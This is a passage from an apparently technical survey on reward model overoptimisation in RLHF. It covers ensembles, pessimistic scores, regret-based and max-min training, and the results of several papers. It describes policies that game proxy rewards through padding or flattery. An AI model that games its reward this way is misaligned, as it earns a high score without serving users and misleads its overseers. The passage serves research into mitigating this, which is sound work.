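$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, with a gain of $b\,d^*$. The gain is back to zero at $e\,d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the policy is at its best at a divergence of 20, with a gain of 1.8, and is no better than the reference policy at 148. The proxy reward rises the whole way, so a developer who sees only that cannot tell when to stop.

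A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy on it, by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, best-of-$n$ sampling, has a divergence from the reference policy of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 8.4 for 12,500 answers. Gao and colleagues found that, as divergence grows, best-of-$n$ both improves and overoptimises faster than reinforcement learning. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be unsafe for the other.

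In the same experiments, larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones but overoptimised by about as much, and they reached their best gold reward at about the same divergence. A KL penalty could stop a policy from diverging too far, but at a given divergence it raised the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold reward.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on the comparisons, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fitted their results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines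 how a divergence limit should depend on the number of comparisons, which matters to anyone who has to set the limit in advance.

### Combining several reward models

If several reward models fit the same comparisons but disagree about an answer, at least some of them are wrong about it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether a developer can use this disagreement. With $k$ models and $R_i$ for the score from model $i$, they compared three ways of combining the scores:

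$$\bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

The mean is not cautious, because one model's error can raise a bad answer above a good one. Suppose four models give a bad answer 1 point and a fifth mistakenly gives it 11, while all five give a good answer 2 points. The bad answer's mean is 3, so training on the mean would favor it. The bad answer scores 1 under the minimum and 1.4 under the variance penalty with $\lambda=0.1$. The good answer still scores 2 under both rules, so training with either would favor it.

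Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion, and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained five proxies on the same data, varying only its order and the random starting values of the output layer. The reward models stayed fixed while the policy trained, as in one-shot deployment.

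With best-of-$n$ sampling and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single proxy by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to any overoptimisation, but the mean did with noisy labels. Coste and colleagues also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Here the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only with an added KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which made the final policy considerably worse.

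They also measured the variance among the five proxies' scores during training. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% when the policy optimised the score with the variance penalty. Optimising the mean evidently led the policy towards answers that only some proxies overrated.

### Errors that every member shares

The flipped labels were random, so they could easily lead different proxies to make different mistakes. Human annotators also make consistent mistakes. If they tend to prefer padded answers, every reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward padding. The models will then agree on the wrong score, and no rule based only on their disagreement will lower it.

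Agreement among reward models can be misleading when their errors are correlated. Suppose each of ten models has errors with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.9. The average of the ten scores then has an error variance of 0.91, hardly better than a single model. But the expected variance among the ten scores is only 0.1. A developer who uses this as the error variance of the average will underestimate it by a factor of about nine.

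*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied ensembles with both best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, but that their members can fail in the same ways. Taking the minimum of the members' scores could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

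More recent results give ensembles only modest support. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared an ensemble with a single reward model on how often each ranked a new pair of answers correctly. With 40,000 training comparisons and a base model of 2 billion parameters, the ensemble raised accuracy from 68.8% to 69.9% on data like the training data. With 400,000 comparisons, the ensemble lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, from 68.2% to 67.0%. Such small changes suggest that the ensemble's members made many of the same mistakes, although ranking accuracy is not the same as resistance to optimisation.

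Duan and colleagues instead changed how a single reward model represents answers. Their model describes each answer by a list of non-negative factors and scores it by a weighted sum. It treats both the factors and the weights as uncertain, and training pushes most of them towards zero, which is meant to discard cues that only happen to accompany good answers. The method reduced length bias, an error that ensemble members are likely to share. On test pairs whose worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model.

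In a best-of-$n$ test, the new model's scores stayed in line with the gold reward as optimisation increased, while those of an ordinary reward model did not. The evidence from a trained policy is weaker. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a policy trained on the new reward model won 50% of comparisons against the language model it was trained from and tied 28%. This result does not show how much better the policy was than one trained on an ordinary reward model.

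### An adversary who pays to change the reward

The minimum and the variance penalty began as rules of thumb. Hahami and colleagues derive both, along with the mean, from one robust optimisation problem. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution $p$ of possible rewards instead of a single number. With an ensemble, $p$ can simply put equal probability on each member's score. An adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$, but has to pay $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence. The cautious score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

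$$\tilde r(x,y)=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

To solve this, let $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting $Q^*$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log C.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$. The cautious score is therefore

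$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can hardly afford to change anything, and the score approaches the mean. When $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free. The adversary then puts all the probability on the lowest reward, and the score approaches the minimum. In between, we can expand the score in powers of $1/\beta$:

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots,$$

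where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $p$, and $\kappa_3$ measures its asymmetry. If $p$ is a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero. What remains is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

In a hypothetical ensemble of ten reward models, eight give an answer 4 points and two give it 0, so the mean is 3.2. The table shows the exact score, the variance-only approximation, and the total probability the adversary puts on the two low scores, which starts at 20%.

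| $\beta$ | Probability on the two low scores | Exact score | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 93% | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 0.40 | −2.49 |

Moving all the probability to the two low scores incurs a penalty of $\beta\log 5$. At $\beta=0.25$ the penalty is only 0.40, so the adversary makes the move, and the score falls to 0.40. At $\beta=10$ the penalty would be 16, so the adversary shifts only a little probability. The exact score can never fall below the lowest member's score, because the average reward under $Q$ is at least that high and the penalty is never negative. The variance formula can fall below it, and at $\beta=0.25$ it gives −2.49, although no member scores the answer below 0.

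Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because the shape of $p$ is hard to estimate from a few members. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. In a small sample, a single very low score can also dominate the exact formula when $\beta$ is small. A developer who prefers the variance formula could at least stop the result from falling below the lowest member's score.

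Uncertainty alone does not justify a lower score. The same paper derives an optimistic score, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, by treating a high reward as evidence that an answer is good and averaging over the model's uncertainty. At $\beta=1$, the contested answer scores about 3.78, which is above the mean. The reason to score pessimistically is that optimisation favours answers whose scores are too high.

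### When disagreement is the wrong measure

The formula is only as good as the distribution $p$. If all ten members in the example mistakenly gave the answer 4 points, the cautious score would be 4 at every $\beta$. The paper reports no experiments showing how well the formula works with real reward models.

Differences between reward models' scores can also be meaningless. Training on comparisons does not fix the overall level of the scores for a prompt, so two models can rank every pair of answers identically and still give scores several points apart. If one model in an ensemble scores everything lower than the others for this reason, the minimum always comes from that model and the others have no effect. Developers therefore have to put the models' scores on a common scale before combining them.

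The size of the uncertainty also matters. Comparison data usually records only which answer an annotator preferred, so a slight preference counts as much as a certain one. Hahami and colleagues argue that this makes a reward model's confidence less reliable, and suggest recording how sure annotators are. This would help with close calls, but not with annotators who are confidently wrong.

Taking the lowest score for each answer separately can also be more cautious than training a policy against the single worst reward function, because different reward functions may give the lowest scores to different answers.

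### Publishing a cautious score

A developer can publish this score as a fixed reward model. It depends only on the prompt, the answer and the ensemble, so nobody has to update it as the policy changes. However, $\beta$ is difficult to choose. In the derivation, $\beta$ sets the size of the adversary's penalty, but Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the coefficient of the policy's own KL penalty for simplicity, noting that the two could differ. A developer who publishes a reward model may not know which coefficient others will use.

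If the two values are equal, the score has a neat effect on the policy. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, which here equals

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]}.$$

This is the harmonic mean of the factors $e^{R_i/\beta}$ that the individual members would give. Averaging the scores first would give the geometric mean, which is higher unless all the scores are equal. A few low factors pull a harmonic mean down sharply, so a few members can keep an answer rare by giving it low scores.

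If the values differ, this protection can fail. Suppose the developer publishes the scores for $\beta=1$, and a second answer gets 1 point from all ten members. The contested answer scores 1.54. If both answers are equally likely under the reference policy, a policy trained with a KL coefficient of 1 gives the contested answer about 1.7 times as often as the other. With a coefficient of 0.1, the policy gives it about 220 times as often. If the developer had calculated the scores for $\beta=0.1$, the contested answer would have scored only 0.16, and the policy trained with a coefficient of 0.1 would have strongly preferred the other answer.

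The developer could choose the smallest coefficient that anyone is likely to use, since the cautious score falls as $\beta$ falls. At the extreme, this means publishing the minimum score across members. But then a single member that scores a good answer too low can make it look bad, and people who optimise gently get a more cautious score than they need. The bank faces the same trade-off when it has to choose a threshold for an unknown reach.

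### Regret instead of value

A policy's worst-case value can be low just because every answer to a prompt might be worth less than its score. No choice of policy can avoid that. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore look at regret, which is the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy for the same reward. (They are a different team from the Wang, Wang and Johansson of the previous section.)

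Their uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball of reward distributions around the learned scores. Because only average rewards affect a policy's value, the set reduces to something simple. For each prompt, the true rewards $s_i$ of the possible answers may differ from the learned scores $\hat r_i$ by a total of at most $\delta$. With $\pi_i$ for the probability of answer $i$, the worst-case value is

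$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i,$$

because the adversary lowers the reward of the most common answer. The worst-case regret is

$$\delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

Here the adversary raises the reward of an answer that has a high score but that the policy does not give often enough.

Suppose three answers have learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the total error is at most 3. The table compares the policy that always gives the first answer with the policies that do best on each measure.

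| Policy | Probabilities | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first answer | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Best worst-case value | ½, ½, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | ⅔, ⅓, 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

A policy chosen to protect value gives the first two answers equally often, although one has a higher score. A policy chosen to limit regret favours the first answer but still sometimes gives the second. As $\delta$ grows, both policies spread over more answers.

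If the learned scores are right, the regret-based policy earns 2.67 and the value-based policy earns 2.5. If the first answer is instead padding worth 0, which the set allows, the regret-based policy earns 0.67 and the value-based policy earns 1. Being less cautious helps when the highest-scored answer deserves its score, but hurts when that answer games the score.

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-based policy earns at least as much true reward whenever the learned scores rank all the answers correctly. This is a weak argument for using it against gaming, because if the ranking were correct, there would be nothing to protect against and always giving the top answer would be better still. The theorem shows that limiting regret gives up less true reward when caution is unnecessary.

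### Absolute and relative coverage

A second comparison takes into account which answers the training data covered. Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability of an answer in those data, and suppose that the reward model's average error on such data is at most $\varepsilon$. An answer that is rare in the data can have a very large error without affecting this average much. The paper calls the following two quantities concentrability coefficients, and they measure how far a policy relies on rare answers:

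$$C(\pi)=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},\qquad C_{\text{rel}}(\pi',\pi)=\max_{x,y}\frac{|\pi'(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)|}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

A policy's worst-case value is its learned value minus $\varepsilon\,C(\pi)$, where $C(\pi)$ measures the policy's absolute coverage. The regret calculation credits a competing policy $\pi'$ with only $\varepsilon\,C_{\text{rel}}(\pi',\pi)$, where $C_{\text{rel}}$ measures relative coverage, which depends only on where the two policies differ.

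For example, suppose we treat all padded answers as a single answer that makes up 1% of the data. One policy pads 40% of its answers and a competitor pads 45%. The first policy's absolute coefficient is 40, but the relative coefficient is 5, because any error in the score for padding affects both policies almost equally. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the allowance for error is 2 for the value and 0.25 for the regret.

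This advantage disappears if the competitor never pads, since the relative coefficient is then also 40. The regret guarantee has to cover every policy that would be best under some reward in the set. If the developer seriously doubts whether padding is worth anything, one of those policies will never pad. Relative coverage therefore helps most when the developer is choosing among policies that rely on the same doubtful answers to a similar extent.

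### Testing regret against value

To apply this to a language model, Wang and colleagues sample 16 answers to each prompt and add a bonus to their scores. The bonus goes mainly to high-scoring answers that the current policy rarely gives, which keeps the policy from settling on one answer. In the main version, the method shares the bonus among the answers and increases it as the policy moves away from the reference policy, on the reasoning that errors tend to grow with distance. A standard inequality supports this reasoning, but it gives no useful limit if the errors have heavy tails under the reference policy.

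They trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on a proxy reward model with about 184 million parameters, which agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. None of the methods used a KL penalty. The table shows each policy's highest gold reward, measured as improvement over the starting policy and averaged over five runs. GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt.

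| Method | Highest gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Regret, bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Regret, main version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

Protecting the worst-case value did worse than using no protection. The main regret method did best, but the simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one answer, did slightly worse than plain GRPO. The improvement therefore depends on both the choice of regret and how the method distributes and adjusts the bonus.

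The poor results for ensembles are hard to interpret because their five members started from small general-purpose language models, while the other methods used a larger model already trained as a reward model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how an ensemble of equally good reward models would have performed.

Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to help set the size of the bonus and the other settings. Getting the highest gold reward also requires knowing when to stop training. A developer with one attempt would need a reliable judge to choose the settings and the stopping point, and a judge that good could have labelled more training data. All the methods, including the regret method, can deteriorate once the policy moves too far from where it started. The methods gave similar results with a more accurate proxy, which agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs,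 so robust training mattered less than having a better reward model.

The bonus also depends on how often the current policy gives each answer, so it changes throughout training. A developer who controls the training can recalculate it at every step. Someone who publishes a reward model for others can't build the bonus into the model's scores and has to rely on users to add it.

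## Can the policy be trained against every plausible reward?

A developer who runs the policy's training can leave the reward model as it is and train the policy to maximise its worst-case reward across all the true reward functions the developer considers possible. The ordinary KL penalty already does a version of this.

### What a KL penalty protects against

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a policy trained with a penalty behaves as if an adversary could change its rewards within limits. Write $R$ for the score and $d(y)$ for the amount by which it overrates answer $y$, so that the true reward is $R-d$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the adversary may choose any $d$ that satisfies

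$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{d/\beta}\big]\le 1,$$

where the average is over the reference policy's answers.

To see why, call this average $C$ and define $\pi_d=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{d/\beta}/C$. A KL divergence is never negative, so

$$0\le\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_d)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[d]+\beta\log C.$$

Since $C\le1$, the last term is at most zero, and the average overrating $\mathbb{E}_\pi[d]$ cannot exceed $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The choice $d=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ reaches this limit and satisfies the condition. Therefore

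$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\min_d\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R-d].$$

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a short correct answer four times as often as a padded one, and the reward model scores the short answer 0 and the padded one 1. With $\beta=1$, the trained policy pads about 40% of its answers. The worst error the adversary is allowed overrates the padded answer by 0.70 and underrates the short one by 0.30, so the true reward for both is 0.30. At every optimum, the adversary's worst error likewise makes all answers worth the same, so switching between them would not raise the policy's reward.

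Brekelmans and colleagues show that a stronger penalty allows larger errors, although earlier work had suggested the opposite. The condition on $d$ implies that no allowed error can overrate an answer by more than $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. For the padded answer, this limit is 1.6 points at $\beta=1$ and 0.32 at $\beta=0.2$.

The guarantee sets a minimum on the reward the trained policy earns, but it doesn't ensure that training improves the policy. Suppose the short answer is really worth 2 and the padded one 0, which the condition allows. The trained policy then earns 1.19, well above the guaranteed 0.30. But the reference policy earned 1.6, so the developer would have done better not to train.

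### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) defines reward hacking as a policy trained on a proxy earning less true reward than the reference policy did.

Their framework covers both single answers and tasks with many steps, such as controlling traffic. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. For an assistant that gives one answer per prompt, the state is the prompt and the action is the answer. A policy's value is the average reward over its occupancy measure.

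A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r$, measured over the pairs that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), the training method that goes with this definition, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}]-\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. With $L=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$, the chi-squared divergence is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L^2]-1$. It reacts to rare behaviour much more strongly than KL does. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times, the KL divergence is about 14, while the square root of the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000.

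### The worst reward for a given correlation

ORPO still trains on a single proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against every reward that has the assumed correlation with it. (Liu, Shi and Sun, who wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, are a different team.)

Let $P$ be the proxy, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The uncertainty set is

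$$\mathcal R=\big\{R:\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R]=0,\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R^2]=1,\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R\,P]=r\big\}.$$

Fixing the mean and variance of $R$ loses no generality, because other values would shift and rescale every policy's reward in the same way. The objective is $\max_\pi\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R]$.

The constraints concern the reference policy's behaviour, and the objective concerns the new policy's. A change of measure puts both on the same footing, since $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L\,R]$. Liu and colleagues then solve the inner problem with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter way. Every reward in the set has the form

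$$R=r\,P+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;U,$$

where $U$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and does not correlate with $P$. Write $g=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]$ for the policy's gain on the proxy. Because $U$ averages to zero and does not correlate with $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L\,U]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(L-1-gP)\,U\big]\ \ge\ -\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(L-1-gP)^2\big]}=-\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The middle step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The adversary reaches the limit by making $U$ proportional to $-(L-1-gP)$, which gives the closed form

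$$\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R]=r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

Theorem 1 in the paper follows directly. If the true reward is in the set, and the policy only does things the reference policy sometimes does, then the policy's true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least this amount, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy.

Suppose training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations and the chi-squared divergence is 5. The second square root is then 1. With $r=0.9$, the guaranteed gain is $1.8-0.44=1.36$. With $r=0.4$ it is $0.8-0.92=-0.12$, so the policy might be worse than the one the developer started with. The guarantee is positive for a policy that gains on the proxy exactly when

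$$r^2+\frac{g^2}{\chi^2}>1,$$

which here means a correlation above 0.45.

ORPO also yields a lower bound on the true gain. Exchanging the roles of $P$ and $R$ in the argument above gives $\big(g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}\big)/r$, or 1.14 and −0.12 in the two cases. This bound is looser, but it is positive under exactly the same condition. Both methods therefore identify the same policies as certain to beat the reference policy, but they rank those policies differently.

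An invented example shows which policies do well under the max-min objective. The reference policy gives a curt answer half the time, a padded one a quarter of the time and a flattering one a quarter of the time. The normalised proxy scores these −1, 1 and 1. A policy that always pads and a policy that pads half the time and flatters the other half both gain 1 on the proxy. The chi-squared divergence is 3 for always padding and 1 for the mixture. With $r=0.6$, the guaranteed gain is −0.53 for always padding and 0.60 for the mixture. Always padding has the lower guarantee because its true reward also depends on any difference between padding and flattery, and the proxy gives no information about that difference.

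The guarantee of 0.60 still depends on the assumed correlation. Any reward that correlates at 0.6 with this proxy must rate the curt answer below the average of the other two. If annotators were wrong about that, the true reward would correlate negatively with the proxy and lie outside the set.

### Estimating how far the policy has moved

Nobody knows the occupancy measures exactly, so in each round Liu and colleagues collect behaviour from the current policy and train a second network, the discriminator, to tell it apart from the reference policy's behaviour. A perfectly trained discriminator would output $\log L$, from which they can compute the chi-squared divergence. PPO then updates the policy to increase the worst-case reward. In a small discrete environment, the developer can count visits instead of training a discriminator.

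The original ORPO code updated the discriminator only a few times per round. In a traffic simulation, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4. This is about $2\log2$, the loss of a discriminator that always outputs zero and so detects no difference between the two policies. With many more updates, the loss fell below 0.2. In that simulation, ORPO had therefore been using a poor estimate of the quantity it was supposed to penalise.

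Accurate estimates also need a lot of data. Liu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many samples.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues trained policies with five random seeds in each of five environments.

- Traffic: the proxy scores speed, acceleration and distance between vehicles, while the true reward replaces speed with commuting time.
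- Pandemic: the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- Glucose: the proxy is the expected cost to the patient, and the true reward uses a measure of blood glucose.
- Tomato: the proxy counts watered tomatoes but adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- Language model: the proxy is a model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion provides the true reward.

The table gives each policy's reward in standard deviations relative to the reference policy, which scores 0. ORPO* is ORPO with the better-trained discriminator. The worst-case figures leave out behaviour that the reference policy never showed.

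| Environment | $r$ | True: ORPO | True: ORPO* | True: max-min | Worst: ORPO | Worst: ORPO* | Worst: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
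| Language model | 0.4 | 8.3 | – | 5.4 | −1.8 | – | −0.1 |

Max-min training improved the worst case over ORPO in every environment, by factors from about 1.1 in Tomato to about 84,000 in Pandemic. ORPO did better on the true reward in three of the five environments, but its settings were chosen by searching for the highest true reward, an advantage a developer would not have. In the pandemic simulation, ORPO's policy ended up below the reference policy, and max-min training prevented that. In the language model test, an ensemble of reward models raised the true reward by less than either method.

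Every worst-case figure in the table is negative, while the reference policy scores 0. By the standard that max-min training optimises, keeping the reference policy would therefore have been better in all five environments. In theory, the true optimum can't score below the reference policy, so training must have stopped far from it, or the estimates must have been poor. The closed form implies that the max-min policy in Traffic had a chi-squared divergence of about 80,000, which is too large for any realistic correlation to make its guarantee positive. The language model came much closer. Its guarantee would have been positive with the same behaviour if the correlation had been about 0.5 instead of 0.4.

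The better-trained discriminator improved ORPO's worst case in all four environments where Liu and colleagues tried it. In Traffic, it also halved the time spent on behaviour that the reference policy never showed. But the true reward fell sharply in Traffic and Tomato. A more accurate penalty restrains the policy more, which lowers the true reward if the behaviour it suppresses was good.

Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 plausible rewards at each of several correlations for Traffic and Pandemic to look beyond the single worst reward. The max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over much of the range of correlations.

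### Choosing the correlation

The developer has to choose $r$, and a bad choice can leave the policy worse than no training would. Liu and colleagues report true rewards for nine values of $r$ in every environment except the language model. Of these 36 max-min policies, only 13 earned more than the reference policy. In Traffic, only those trained with $r$ set to 0.3 or 0.4 did. ORPO did about as well, beating the reference policy at 15 of the 36 matching settings, though those settings covered only a narrow range of penalties.

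Liu and colleagues say that they chose the $r$ whose policy had the best worst-case return, a rule that requires no access to the true reward. Their choice of 0.4 in Tomato doesn't fit this rule. That value ranks seventh of the nine by worst-case return and first by true reward, although its policy also strayed least into behaviour that the reference policy never showed. If they had followed the rule, they would have chosen 0.2 in Tomato, and the selected policy would still have beaten the reference policy in all four environments.

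This is encouraging, but the rule compares figures that aren't directly comparable. A higher $r$ means a smaller set of rewards, so the same policy usually gets a better worst-case figure. The figures also depend on how well each training run went. In Traffic, Liu and colleagues evaluated two policies at $r=0.9$. The one trained with $r=0.3$ had a worst case of −22. The one trained with $r=0.9$ had a worst case of −9,330, though it should have done at least as well.

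A developer who can obtain some true rewards could estimate the correlation instead. The correlation depends only on the reference policy's behaviour, so it can be estimated before training starts. For example, if experts rate 50 answers and their ratings correlate with the proxy at 0.6, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.75. Training with the lower end also covers higher correlations, as long as the policy gains on the proxy. For future work, Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall, across values of $r$, from the best policy for each value.

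### Rewards built from known features

The set contains many rewards that no designer would consider, because the adversary can choose a value for every state and action as long as the averages satisfy the constraints. A designer who knows what the true reward depends on can restrict the set to weighted sums of known features, $R=\theta^\top\phi$, with the same three constraints and no negative weights. Liu and colleagues call this Linear Max-Min.

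The method first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally large under the reference policy. Each worst-case weight then has a simple formula, and a numerical search finds the three multipliers in the formula. However, the method requires the weights on the transformed features to be non-negative. Each transformed feature is a mixture of the original ones, so the set of weights the method searches isn't quite the one the designer specified.

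The table shows the worst case over weighted sums, first of the proxy's features and then of the true reward's features, some of which were missing from training.

| Policy | Traffic, proxy features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy features | Pandemic, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| ORPO* | −0.44 | −0.45 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
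| Linear Max-Min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

When the true reward used only the features from training, Linear Max-Min was the only method to beat the reference policy in the worst case. This advantage disappeared when the true reward included a feature that training had left out, such as commuting time or political cost. Linear Max-Min then did worse than ordinary max-min training in Traffic, but still did better in Pandemic. Its true reward was 16.5 in Traffic, close to ORPO's, and 3.7 in Pandemic, the highest of any method.

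The worst-case weights are meant to show a designer which features a policy could exploit, but in Traffic the weights from training conflicted with those from the final evaluation. During training, acceleration had the largest weight and the distance between vehicles had almost none, while in the final evaluation the order was reversed.

### Guarding the direction of each update

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) applies robustness to individual training updates. It starts from Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that samples several answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the average score from that answer's score. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An error in the reward model does the most direct harm when it changes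 the sign of the advantage.

They therefore ask how much the reward model would have to change for the sign to flip. Suppose the score is linear in the model's internal features $h$, with weights $w$, and let $\bar h$ be the average features of the answers to one prompt. The advantage of answer $j$ is $A_j=w^\top(h_j-\bar h)$. Changing the weights by $\delta$ changes it by $\delta^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, which is at most $\|\delta\|\,\|h_j-\bar h\|$. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

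$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

The algebra is the same as for the reach, except that here the features stay fixed and the weights move. Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO) assumes that the weights may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ and replaces each advantage with its worst-case value, $(1-\epsilon/\Delta_j)A_j$. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, but their features lie 0.5 and 4 away from the average. Dividing advantage by distance gives radii $\Delta_j$ of 2 and 0.25. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the advantages become 0.75 and −1, so training now discourages the unusual answer.

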